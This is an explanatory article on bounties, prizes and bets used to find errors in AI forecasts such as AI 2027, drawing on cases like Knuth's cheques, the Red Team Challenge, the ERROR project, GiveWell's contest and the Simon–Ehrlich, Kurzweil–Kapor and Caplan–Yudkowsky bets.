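# Bounties, prizes and bets for finding errors in AI forecasts

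## What can be wrong in a forecast, and four ways to pay for finding it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Some people who publish such forecasts offer money to anyone who can show them wrong. They pay for mistakes readers find, for arguments that change their minds, and for rival forecasts, and they bet against people who disagree. The offers have ranged from $100 for an error to $1.5 million for a sufficiently persuasive argument.

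Much larger sums can depend on the forecasts themselves. In 2022 Nick Beckstead announced a set of prizes from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, and wrote that correcting its beliefs about AI could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the disputed beliefs are about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2030 against events until 2030, but people can inspect its facts, code and reasoning now. In the best-known recent example, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Parts of such a scenario can be checked against events early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that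 progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Even so, that November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work down. They also asked readers to correct any mistakes in the modelling. Readers could start looking for those immediately, about a year before anyone could check the predicted date.

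### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a false factual statement. A graph on the AI 2027 website put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 30 minutes. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, in this case 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. The correct figure was 15 minutes, as anyone who opened the original measurements could see.

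A fault in the model or code takes more work to find. METR, the research organisation that produces the time-horizon measurements, fits a curve to each AI's results. The curve gives the chance *p* that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fitting code also contained a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little flatter than the data warranted. The strongest AIs succeed at most of METR's tasks, so for them a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which made *h* too large. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

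In the same analysis, METR tried other reasonable curve shapes on the data, and some of them lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. That is a bigger change than the mistake caused, but the original choice of curve was a matter of judgement rather than an error.

A forecast can rest on a weak inference even when every number and every line of code is correct. *AI 2027* estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at an unaided human pace, and that AI researchers would do it in about a year. Steve Newman objected with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole. For example, if 5% of the work could go no faster than before, the whole could go at most 20 times faster. Ryan Greenblatt argued in reply that an AI better than the best people at every research task would leave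 no work at human speed, so a serious version of the objection has to be about the computing power that experiments need. The AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* endorses his reply. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether the conclusion follows.

The last kind of possible error is a probability that others think is too high or too low. Beckstead put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20% by blending several rough considerations, including the likely progress of hardware and algorithms and the recent record of deep learning. Someone else could accept each of these, weigh them differently and say 5% or 50%, and there is no document to check the number against.

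### Four ways to pay

Each of these faults calls for a different kind of payment. An error bounty pays a fixed amount to anyone who finds a mistake in a published work. A mind-changing prize rewards an argument that changes the publisher's or funder's stated probability. The other two are bets and prizes for rival forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, has offered all four at once. Its *About Us* page lists $100 for an error, at least $250 for a changed mind, bets on request and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

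| Instrument | Who pays | Who judges | When it pays | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bounty | The publisher | Usually the publisher, against a source or the code | Once someone confirms the error | False statements; faults in the model or code |
| Mind-changing prize | The publisher or funder | The same people, sometimes with an outside panel | When the stated probability moves, or after a contest closes | Weak inferences, and probabilities that rest on them |
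| Bet | The loser | A named judge, or the two sides themselves, by written conditions | When the event happens or the deadline passes | Disputed probabilities |
| Prize for a rival forecast | The publisher | The publisher, on quality | After the rival forecast appears | Weak inferences about how events fit together |

Error bounties work where an outsider could settle the matter by checking a reference source. MiroMind, an AI company, sets out its rules for one in *What counts as a wrong answer*. It pays $100 for each verified factual error, non-existent reference or reasoning error in its system's answers. It requires an authoritative source for a factual correction, checks a suspect citation in at least two databases, and pays only the first person to report a given error. It excludes predictions because, it argues, nobody can show them wrong until much later, and even then it is hard to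 separate a fault in the model from ordinary uncertainty. A forecaster who copied these rules would pay for corrections to the facts, references and reasoning behind a forecast, but not to the forecast itself.

A flat fee also pays the same for every error, however much the error matters. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters behind the scenario say they believe that correcting some key inputs to an older model of AI progress by Davidson moves its central date for economy-transforming AI from about 2040 to about 2030. At $100 an error, finding one of those wrong inputs earns the same as finding a wrong year in a footnote.

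Mind-changing prizes fix this by tying the money to a correction's effect on the forecast. Even a good correction earns nothing, or at most a consolation prize, if it leaves the probability unchanged. However, the judge is usually the person whose mind entrants are trying to change, and may have a reputation or a budget that depends on the current forecast. Beckstead conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the field would admit to a mistake. The Future Fund's plan therefore included a check by a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. That record covers shorter-term events, as Beckstead also noted, so the panel could offer impartiality but no proven skill at predicting when AGI will arrive.

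The prize for a rival forecast is meant to bring out what the original left aside, and entrants don't have to refute anything. A writer called Yitzi answered AI 2027 with a scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the decisive advances until the next decade. Nothing in it proves AI 2027 wrong, but a reader who compares the two can see how much AI 2027 depends on several years without a serious interruption. Judging the entries is a matter of taste, but the AI Futures Project tried to show its standard by naming three existing scenarios that would have qualified.

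Neither side of a bet has to persuade the other, so bets are well suited to disagreements that argument has failed to resolve. But a bet is a poor way to learn why a forecast was wrong, because the winner doesn't have to explain the result to the loser.

### From odds to a probability

Suppose Ben bets Ana that by the end of 2030 an AI will run a profitable company without human help. Ben stakes $100 and Ana stakes $300. If it happens Ben gains $300, and if it does not he loses $100. Let *p* be the probability of the event. The bet is worth nothing on average to either side when Ben's expected gain equals his expected loss:

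300 × *p* = 100 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 100 / 400 = 25%

This is the probability implied by the odds, which are the ratio of the two stakes, here 3 to 1. It equals the stake of the person betting on the event divided by the sum of both stakes.

People rarely bet at odds where they expect to gain nothing. If Ben believes the chance is 40%, he expects to make 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100, or $60. If Ana believes it is 10%, she expects to make 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300, which is also $60. If both care only about expected winnings, an outsider learns little more from the bet than that Ben's probability is above 25% and Ana's is below it. Beckstead's 20% was more informative because he defined his probabilities as the odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet. For 20%, that means staking $20 against $80.

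Ben also has to consider counterparty risk, the chance that Ana will not pay if she loses. If he puts that chance at one in ten, a win is worth $270 to him on average instead of $300, and he needs at least a 27% probability of winning to break even. This risk matters more the longer the bet runs.

### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose no AI has run a profitable company by the end of 2030, and Ana collects $100. This outcome alone doesn't show that Ben's 40% was too high. It may have been exactly right, because an event with a 40% chance is more likely not to happen.

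The same goes for a 20% forecast. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives an event a 20% chance while the second gives it 60%. If the event does not happen, the first had given that outcome 80% and the second 40%, so the reader should favour the first by 2 to 1. If it does happen, the first had given it 20% and the second 60%, so the reader should favour the second by 3 to 1. Either result is some evidence about which forecaster to trust, but hardly enough to dismiss the other.

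Outcomes can reveal poor calibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them should happen. Checking this takes more cases than one might think. If ten unrelated events each really have a 20% chance, there is about an 11% chance that none of them happens. With a hundred such events, the count will usually be between 12 and 28.

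Forecasts of AGI do not supply a hundred cases, though short-range questions come closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey that asked people to forecast AI progress over the year. A survey repeated annually builds up a record fairly quickly. That record is direct evidence about forecasts one year ahead, but we can only guess whether it carries over to forecasts fifteen years ahead.

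### Which date, and in whose words

People who argue over AI dates often mean different things by a date, such as the mode, which is the single most likely date, or the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with smaller chances for every later year. The mode is 2027. The running total reaches 47% at the end of 2029 and 57% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. This forecaster could honestly write a scenario set in 2027 and still turn down an even-money bet on AGI arriving that year, because the bet is only worth taking if the chance is above 50%.

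Possible delays make the two dates differ. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None is likely on its own, so the most likely story includes none of them. But if they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, about 34%, so at least one probably will.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers in early 2026 wrongly compared AI 2027's modal year with newer figures based on medians, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of 2028 for AGI when the scenario was published, and by January 2026 he had moved it to the end of 2030.

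A bet forces both sides to pick one date and write resolution criteria, the conditions that decide who wins. In one of the AI Futures Project's own bets, with $100 on each side, Diego Basch wagered that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and Guillermo Rauch agreed to judge. Even with a deadline and a judge, most of the difficulty is in wording the milestone. Ana and Ben, for example, would have to decide whether a human who signs the tax return counts as help. Beckstead described AGI as a world in which, for any job a person can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less, but he would also have counted any AI that transformed the economy about as deeply. That loose definition is workable for a funder judging its own prize, but harder for two people with money on opposite readings of "about as deeply."

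Forecasts stated in numbers are less open to dispute than forecasts stated in words, but they can still be ambiguous. Suppose two people had bet on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon above ten hours, with METR as the source. METR's estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes on its full set of tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on only the tasks it keeps private. Unless the criteria named the set of tasks, each side could cite a METR figure and claim to have won.

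## Paid error-hunting and wagers in science

People in science, publishing and philanthropy have tried most of these methods on work other than AI forecasts. Much of that work was already finished and its text or data was available, so a judge could usually check whether a reported mistake was real.

### Cheques for textbook mistakes

The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays readers who find mistakes in his books. In *Books in Print by Donald E. Knuth* he promises at least $2.56 to the first person who reports a genuine error that is not already on his public lists. The sum is a programmer's joke. Knuth explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that 256 pennies make one hexadecimal dollar, because 100 in base 16 equals 256.

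Knuth defines an error broadly, as anything "technically, historically, typographically, or politically incorrect" (quoted in Drozd (2019), *I Got a Knuth Check for 0x$3.00*). Drozd reported two typographical errors and one historical error in *The Art of Computer Programming* and received three hexadecimal dollars, or $7.68. Because each reward is so small, Knuth has little reason to argue over whether a report counts.

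Knuth's readers do not seem to report errors for the money. Now I Know's *The $2.56 Trophy* repeats his count from 2008, when recipients had cashed only 9 of the first 275 cheques he had sent since the start of 2006. At one error per cheque, or $2.56 each, all 275 would have cost him $704, and the nine cost him $23. Most people kept the cheque as a trophy, and many displayed it with his bank details showing. After this led to fraud, he switched to certificates from the fictional Bank of San Serriffe. A less famous author could not count on readers valuing a signed cheque more than the money.

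Asking for corrections without offering a reward can bring in very few. The psychologist Ruben Arslan put an anonymous form online for reporting errors in his papers and got only one submission, though it led to a published correction. He then set aside half of a research grant for bounties on errors in his own work, as described in *Bug Bounty Program*. He took the idea from software companies that pay hackers to report security flaws.

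### Five hired critics and one manuscript

In 2020 Arslan refereed a more organised attempt, the Red Team Challenge. The psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors offered a completed study that they were ready to submit to a journal. The announcement, *Get your research project reviewed by the Red Team* (2020), promised each of five critics a $200 stipend. The organisers would also give $100 to charity for every new "critical problem", up to $2,000 in all, and Arslan would decide which problems were critical.

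Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) report in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* that 22 people expressed interest and the organisers picked five at random to cover emotion research, study design, statistics, the reproducibility of the code, and a "wildcard" category for any other skill. The critics had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code, which ordinary peer reviewers often lack.

They filed 107 error reports. Arslan reviewed the reports and the study team's responses and found 18 separate issues (Lakens and Tiokhin also give the number as 19), which he graded by severity. The charity donation was $100 for an issue that might invalidate the study's inferences, $20 for a minor problem in reproducing the computations, and $10 for a minor problem that was easy to fix. The donations came to $660, of which $500 was for five major errors. Two of these were limitations of the study's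 key experimental manipulation that the team had not known about. The others were a poorly designed and described power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test, and missing information about the sample.

Including stipends, the exercise cost $1,660, or $332 per major error. That figure excludes Arslan's time, and he had to read about six reports for every distinct issue. Coles and his co-authors held back the manuscript and began a new study to address some of the problems.

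The charity bonus probably had little effect on the result. The critics told the organisers in interviews afterwards that it had not been a strong motive, and that they had enjoyed finding problems for decent pay. In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020), the wildcard critic, who knew nothing about psychology but could read code, said another reason was the open invitation to criticise as much as possible, because people otherwise frown on even constructive criticism, especially of published work.

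The organisers chose not to pay critics only by results, because they feared the critics might find few errors and earn nothing. They also decided against offering co-authorship, because a critic who wants the paper published has a reason to criticise it less. Lakens and Tiokhin firmly conclude only that such a review can be done. They had no comparison group of unpaid critics with the same access, so nobody can tell how much the money mattered.

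### Paying by severity at Bern

ERROR, short for Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research, applies the same idea to published, widely cited papers. Arslan launched it in February 2024 with Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern. Elson thinks science should not have to rely on coincidence to catch errors. His example in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* is an influential 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, in which a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries they had meant to include. Nobody noticed for three years, until a student repeated the analysis for a class.

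ERROR pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus that grows with the severity of the errors, to a maximum of 2,500 francs. The paper's authors get 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. A paper with no errors therefore costs up to 1,500 francs. The budget is 250,000 francs for 100 papers over four years, or 2,500 francs a paper, so ERROR could not afford to pay the top bonus for every paper.

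After the authors reply to the reviewer's report, a member of the project, not the reviewer, decides how severe the errors are by judging whether they affect a core conclusion. In *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, the ruling was "Minor Errors" because the reviewer could reproduce the main results after fixing the code, and the only remaining problems were in areas such as rounding and reporting.

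The first major error the programme found was in a statistical model. Hehman and colleagues had compared police killings across American regions with residents' scores on implicit association tests, which use reaction times to measure unconscious bias. They concluded that White residents' implicit prejudices and stereotypes were associated with disproportionate police killing of Black people, even after adjusting for demographic differences. But *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* found that the outcome variable, a difference between two proportions, did not properly adjust for how many Black people lived in each region.

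Suppose Black people make up 10% of residents and 20% of the people police kill in one region, and 40% and 80% in another. Black people are overrepresented twofold in both, but the difference is 10 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second, only because the second has a larger share of Black residents. When the reviewer used a model that handled this better, the link with stereotypes about weapons was significant, but the link with prejudice no longer was. ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction from the journal.

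The first paper reviewed in the programme fared much better. Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel that included a large literature review, and found only minor mistakes. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack checked 10% of the studies in that review. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all of them, and they found further mistakes but also made some new ones. He calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error and never caught it. Nature reports that he also calculated a 96% chance that the data still contained at least one error of some kind.

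ERROR's main difficulties have been getting authors' consent and finding reviewers, not money. It needs consent partly because only the authors can supply the data, and by August 2024 it had consent for 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. The people with the right skills to review are often doctoral students or junior researchers, who take a risk by criticising senior ones. In July 2025, Elson reported in *The ERROR project* that four reviews were complete, one of which had found a major error. The team would have needed about 35 by then to reach 100 on schedule.

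One of the four papers had a major error, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The four are also not a random sample, because authors who agree to an inspection probably have tidier data than those who do not reply.

A commenter on Elson's account asked whether an author could plant a mistake and share the bounty with a friend who "finds" it. The organisers answered that authors can neither nominate their own papers nor choose their reviewers, and that the error would have to stay in a paper for years until the paper was cited enough to qualify. The project was still active in 2026, when Peer Community In's *PCI Webinar Series* listed a talk on it by Hussey for September. Elson, Hussey and colleagues say in *ERЯOR* that they want to estimate how the benefits of paid checking compare with its costs, including the cost of later grants that build on flawed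 research, but four reviews are far too few for that.

### GiveWell pays for criticism of its estimates

In 2022 GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, ran a contest for critiques of its estimates of how much good a charity does per dollar. These estimates combine studies with GiveWell's own judgements, and nobody can look up the right answer, which makes the contest closer to the problem of forecasts. GiveWell (2022) asked for entries by the end of October and said that excellent ones might change how it allocated millions of dollars.

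GiveWell's contest received 49 entries that met its criteria, one of which was to propose a change that could materially affect the result. GiveWell judged the entries itself and awarded $99,500 in total, with two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and $500 for each of the other 39 entries. It gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier critique had helped to inspire the contest.

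One first prize went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present for a critique of GiveWell's estimate for chlorinating drinking water. They proposed six changes. GiveWell thought one of them had probably identified a real error in its adjustment for other funders' behaviour, but one that made little difference. Another was to include a study that GiveWell had left out of its pooled estimate of how many deaths chlorination prevents. Including it would have changed the pooled result a lot, but GiveWell was comfortable leaving it out because it found the size of the study's effect implausible. No arbiter could have shown that this decision was wrong. Overall, GiveWell expected the entry to change its estimate for one water programme by very roughly 5 to 10%.

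Noah Haber won the other first prize with a criticism of how GiveWell compares programmes. If a funder always picks the highest estimate, it will tend to pick programmes whose estimates are too high. Suppose programme A is worth 10 units per dollar and the funder knows this exactly. Programme B is worth 8, but the funder's estimate of it is equally likely to be 12 or 4. Half the time the funder picks B and gets 8, and the other half it picks A and gets 10. It averages 9, which is worse than always choosing A.

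GiveWell agreed that it should consider handling uncertainty more systematically. It was less sure about Haber's proposal to run many simulations with varying inputs, because this could make its models harder for outsiders to follow. The EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page lists GiveWell's later plan for dealing with uncertainty and a response to an entry on iron fortification.

The largest change GiveWell described came from work that nobody had done for a prize. In July 2022, before the contest opened, the Happier Lives Institute argued that the long-term benefits of deworming children probably fade over time, whereas GiveWell had treated them as constant. GiveWell expected to lower its deworming estimate by 10 to 30% as a result, and thought this would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It did not expect the contest entries to add or remove any recommended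 charity. These figures were best guesses from December 2022, before GiveWell had finished its revisions.

One researcher read every contest entry and logged 100 separate suggestions. Some recommended things that GiveWell was already doing, which the entrants had missed because a calculation was in a separate spreadsheet or a parameter had an unclear name. Others pointed out a confusing, badly structured malaria calculation that GiveWell had already fixed internally, though it hadn't published the fix. Clearer models could reduce this kind of wasted effort, which prize money can do little to prevent.

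### The bet on five metals

The best-known wager about a forecast began in 1980. The economist Julian Simon rejected the idea that the world was running out of resources, and he offered to bet on the price of any raw material at any future date. Meadows, an environmental scientist, recounts that the ecologist Paul Ehrlich accepted. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose a basket containing $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 basket was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would.

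This made the payment proportional to how wrong the loser was. It also limited Ehrlich's possible loss to the basket's starting value, since prices cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

Ehrlich lost the bet even though world population grew by about 850 million during the decade. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives his payment as $576.07 and the average fall in real prices as 36%. The two figures are consistent after adjusting for inflation, because 36% of $1,000 is $360 in 1980 dollars, and the decade's rise of about 60% in consumer prices brings that to roughly $576.

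Many people took the result as proof that technology would keep ahead of scarcity. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) tested that reading by following the price of the same basket from 1900 to 2007, and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, and by a wide margin. In 2024, Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data looked at each metal separately and found that each man would have won about half the time. She still thought the long-run prices fitted Simon's view better.

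Someone can lose most ten-year bets on prices and still be right about the long-run trend. If a price rises by 10% in each of three decades and then halves in the fourth, the person betting on higher prices wins three bets out of four, but the price ends a third lower than it began. Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*. The terms were clear and Ehrlich paid, but the bet showed only how five prices changed between 1980 and 1990.

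### Hanson's markets and Tabarrok's tax

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions tend to reward being popular over being right. He proposed markets in which researchers would bet money on disputed claims. If a contract that pays $1 when a claim turns out to be true trades at 30 cents, the implied probability is about 30%. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading, which moves the price. A funder could put money into the market on a question it cared about and let the traders decide who should investigate and how.

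*Prediction Markets for Science* (2015), a post on Jeff Leek, Roger Peng and Rafael Irizarry's blog Simply Statistics, makes the obvious objection that only an experiment can really show whether a hypothesis is true, and few traders will have run one, so most can only contribute opinions.

Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and let people trade beforehand on which ones would replicate, meaning that a repeat would find the same effect. The market predicted this very well, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018), which concluded that Hanson's idea had been proved right. That conclusion goes a little far, because the traders were predicting the results of experiments that other people had already arranged to run, and the market could not have replaced those experiments.

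The economist Alex Tabarrok made a simpler case for individual bets in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), which was about Nate Silver, a well-known forecaster of American elections. He explained the slogan in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*. People who talk carelessly lose more bets, and betting, like any tax, should also reduce what it taxes, in this case careless talk, because people think harder before they speak.

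The 2012 post also dealt with the worry that a forecaster with money on an election might start to care who wins. Tabarrok suggested putting part of Silver's salary into a blind trust, which would pick a side of the bet at random and tell him which only after the election. Suppose the trust bets at the odds Silver publishes. If he publishes a probability *p* and really believes *q*, he expects to gain nothing on average whatever *p* is, because he is equally likely to be on either side. But the size of his gains and losses does depend on it. Per dollar of the total stake, the average of their squares is

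*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is smallest when *p* = *q*. With $1,000 at stake in total and a true belief of 70%, publishing 70% gives a typical swing of about $458, and publishing 90% gives one of $500. A forecaster who dislikes risk therefore has a reason to be honest, though not a very strong one.

The economist Tyler Cowen feared that expecting scholars to bet would become a tax on ideas in general. Bryan Caplan, who thinks scholars should be ashamed not to bet on their public views, replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, a post on Bet On It, that the norm taxes thinking out loud only when the speaker refuses to back down after constructive criticism. The norm depends on social pressure, since anyone can avoid the tax by declining to bet.

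### Applying this to forecasts

The philosopher Alexander Max Bauer offers a bounty for errors in his own papers. He follows the psychologists Gilad Feldman and Stuart Ritchie in paying only for objective errors, and quotes their rule that these must be "not matters of opinion or interpretation". MiroMind's bounty has the same restriction. Forecasters who publish their models and invite corrections have already given the consent that ERROR struggles to get, but they may not be the forecasters whose work most needs checking.

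ERROR's test for severity is harder to copy, because it depends on whether a core conclusion still holds, and the core conclusion of a forecast is usually a date or a probability. If the date comes directly from a model, the forecaster can correct the error, rerun the model and pay according to how far the date moves. But many forecasters adjust the model's answer by judgement. Suppose a correction moves the model's median for AGI from 2030 to 2036. A forecaster who averages the model's median with an unchanged hunch of 2030 would move to about 2033, and one who relies only on the hunch would not move. A critic can't tell what the correction is worth unless the forecaster has published beforehand how much weight the model gets.

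An outside arbiter would help less with AI forecasts than in the Red Team Challenge, where Arslan could ask whether a flaw invalidated an inference from existing data. The arbiter of a dispute over a forecast would often have to decide how much weight a consideration deserves, which is what the forecaster and the critic already disagree about.

Bettors don't need an agreed standard of error, but they do need an outcome that both sides will accept. Simon and Ehrlich used published metal prices, and traders in the replication market used the results of upcoming experiments. AI forecasters can settle bets on benchmark scores a year or two ahead in a similar way, but not bets on AGI. They can bet on benchmark scores instead, but this has the same weakness as the bet on metals. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 could lose a bet on 2027 benchmark scores and still be right about AGI.

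## Early bets on AI dates, and how to bet on human extinction

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with each man staking $10,000. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. Judges try to tell a computer from a person by text conversation alone. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) gives both men's reasons. Kurzweil expected scientists to understand the brain well enough within 30 years to recreate its powers in machines, which would then learn far faster than people. Kapor thought a computer without human experiences could not fool a smart judge who asked about them.

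Kurzweil and Kapor's bet was the first on Long Bets, which hosts bets that run for years or decades. Every bet there is at even odds, so we can infer only that Kurzweil put the chance above 50% and Kapor put it below. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, helps bettors with the wording and decides the result if they cannot agree. It also holds both stakes from the start, so neither side has to worry that the other will default.

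The stakes count as charitable donations, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money. Kurzweil named the Kurzweil Foundation, and Kapor named the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Long Bets keeps half of the investment growth. The blog post *Long Term Bets* estimates that this would take 41% of the pot for a 30-year bet, assuming 2% inflation and a 4% real return. On roughly the same assumptions, Kapor and Kurzweil's $20,000 would grow to about $96,000 in 27 years, and the charity would get $58,000 of it.

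### Twenty-four hours of interviews

The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) fill in most of the details Turing left out, such as how long the conversations should last. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his stand-in, Kapor or his stand-in, and a third member whom the other two choose. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete against the computer. The judges must not know these people. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, for 24 hours in total. All the candidates may invent a life story.

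Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The rules require at least three such trials in a full session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, which could decide the bet. Suppose a computer is so humanlike that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and each judge calls the lowest-ranked one a machine. It would pass a single trial 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. Its chance of winning the bet for Kurzweil would be 92% if one pass in three trials were enough, but 18% if it had to pass all three. The committee can settle this when it writes the detailed procedures, but two of its three members will be the bettors or their representatives.

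Another rule requires that no machine, not even an external computer, has enhanced the intelligence of any human participant. Read literally, this now excludes nearly everyone. Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change a rule that proves unworkable, and they will probably need to change this one.

The bet is still open, although people have claimed for years that an AI has passed the Turing test. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was hailed as the first to pass in 2014, Kurzweil said he had not won the bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides much better evidence. Participants talked with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told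 it to adopt a humanlike persona.

Kapor's judges would have far longer to catch a mistake. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an account of the same researchers' work, reports conversations of up to 15 minutes, an eighth of the time the bet allows. But GPT-4.5 is an old model by now, and current ones would probably do better.

Kurzweil did not claim victory in a March 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025). He said AI still had to get better at maintaining a consistent personality. He had always expected about five years of disagreement over whether computers were passing the Turing test, and he thought everyone would accept by 2029 that they were.

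Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. But on a separate question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the site's median date was May 2029, which suggests only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. Perhaps the forecasters expected the bet's committee to run an easier test, or different people answered the two questions.

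### Paying the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, even with prepaid stakes and a trusted referee. Econlib's *A Betting Arena* (2010) named as the silliest wager on Long Bets a prediction that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth within ten years, because winning it would mean nothing. Suppose Ben is considering betting Ana $100 that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030. He should refuse at any odds, even if he is nearly certain of disaster, because he would have to pay if he were wrong and nobody would be left to pay him if he were right.

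The solution is for Ana, the optimist, to pay Ben an amount *X* now, which he can use before any extinction happens. If people are still alive at the deadline, he repays a larger amount *Y*.

To find the probability of doom *p* at which Ben breaks even, we also need a discount factor *d*, the value today of a dollar at the deadline. If a dollar then is worth 85 cents to him now, *d* is 0.85. He will have to repay with probability 1 − *p*, so he breaks even when

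*X* = (1 − *p*) × *Y* × *d*, so *p* = 1 − *X*/(*Yd*)

Suppose *X* is 10,000 and *Y* is 20,000. If Ben does not discount the future, *d* is 1 and he breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction. If *d* is 0.85, the figure falls to about 41%. The more he prefers money now, the less likely he has to think extinction is for the bet to be worth taking. When *d* reaches 0.5, the break-even probability is zero, and the bet is a loan he would want even if he saw no risk of extinction.

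### $100 against the end of the world

Caplan, the economist who defends the betting norm, made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims has ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Other clauses cover an unreliable inflation index, the death of either man, and the possibility that everyone is living in a simulation. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if somebody merely builds one and releases it. This last distinction can hardly matter to Caplan, who pointed out that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause,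 because he could not collect in any of those cases.

He saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, $100 doubles in 13 years after inflation, so he could have earned the same return without betting. That rate also makes *d* equal to 0.5, the point at which Yudkowsky's side becomes attractive to someone who sees no danger.

Another reason it is hard to infer Yudkowsky's own probability from the bet is that he proposed it half-jokingly. In a comment under Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival to put that winning streak to good use. He stressed that this did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

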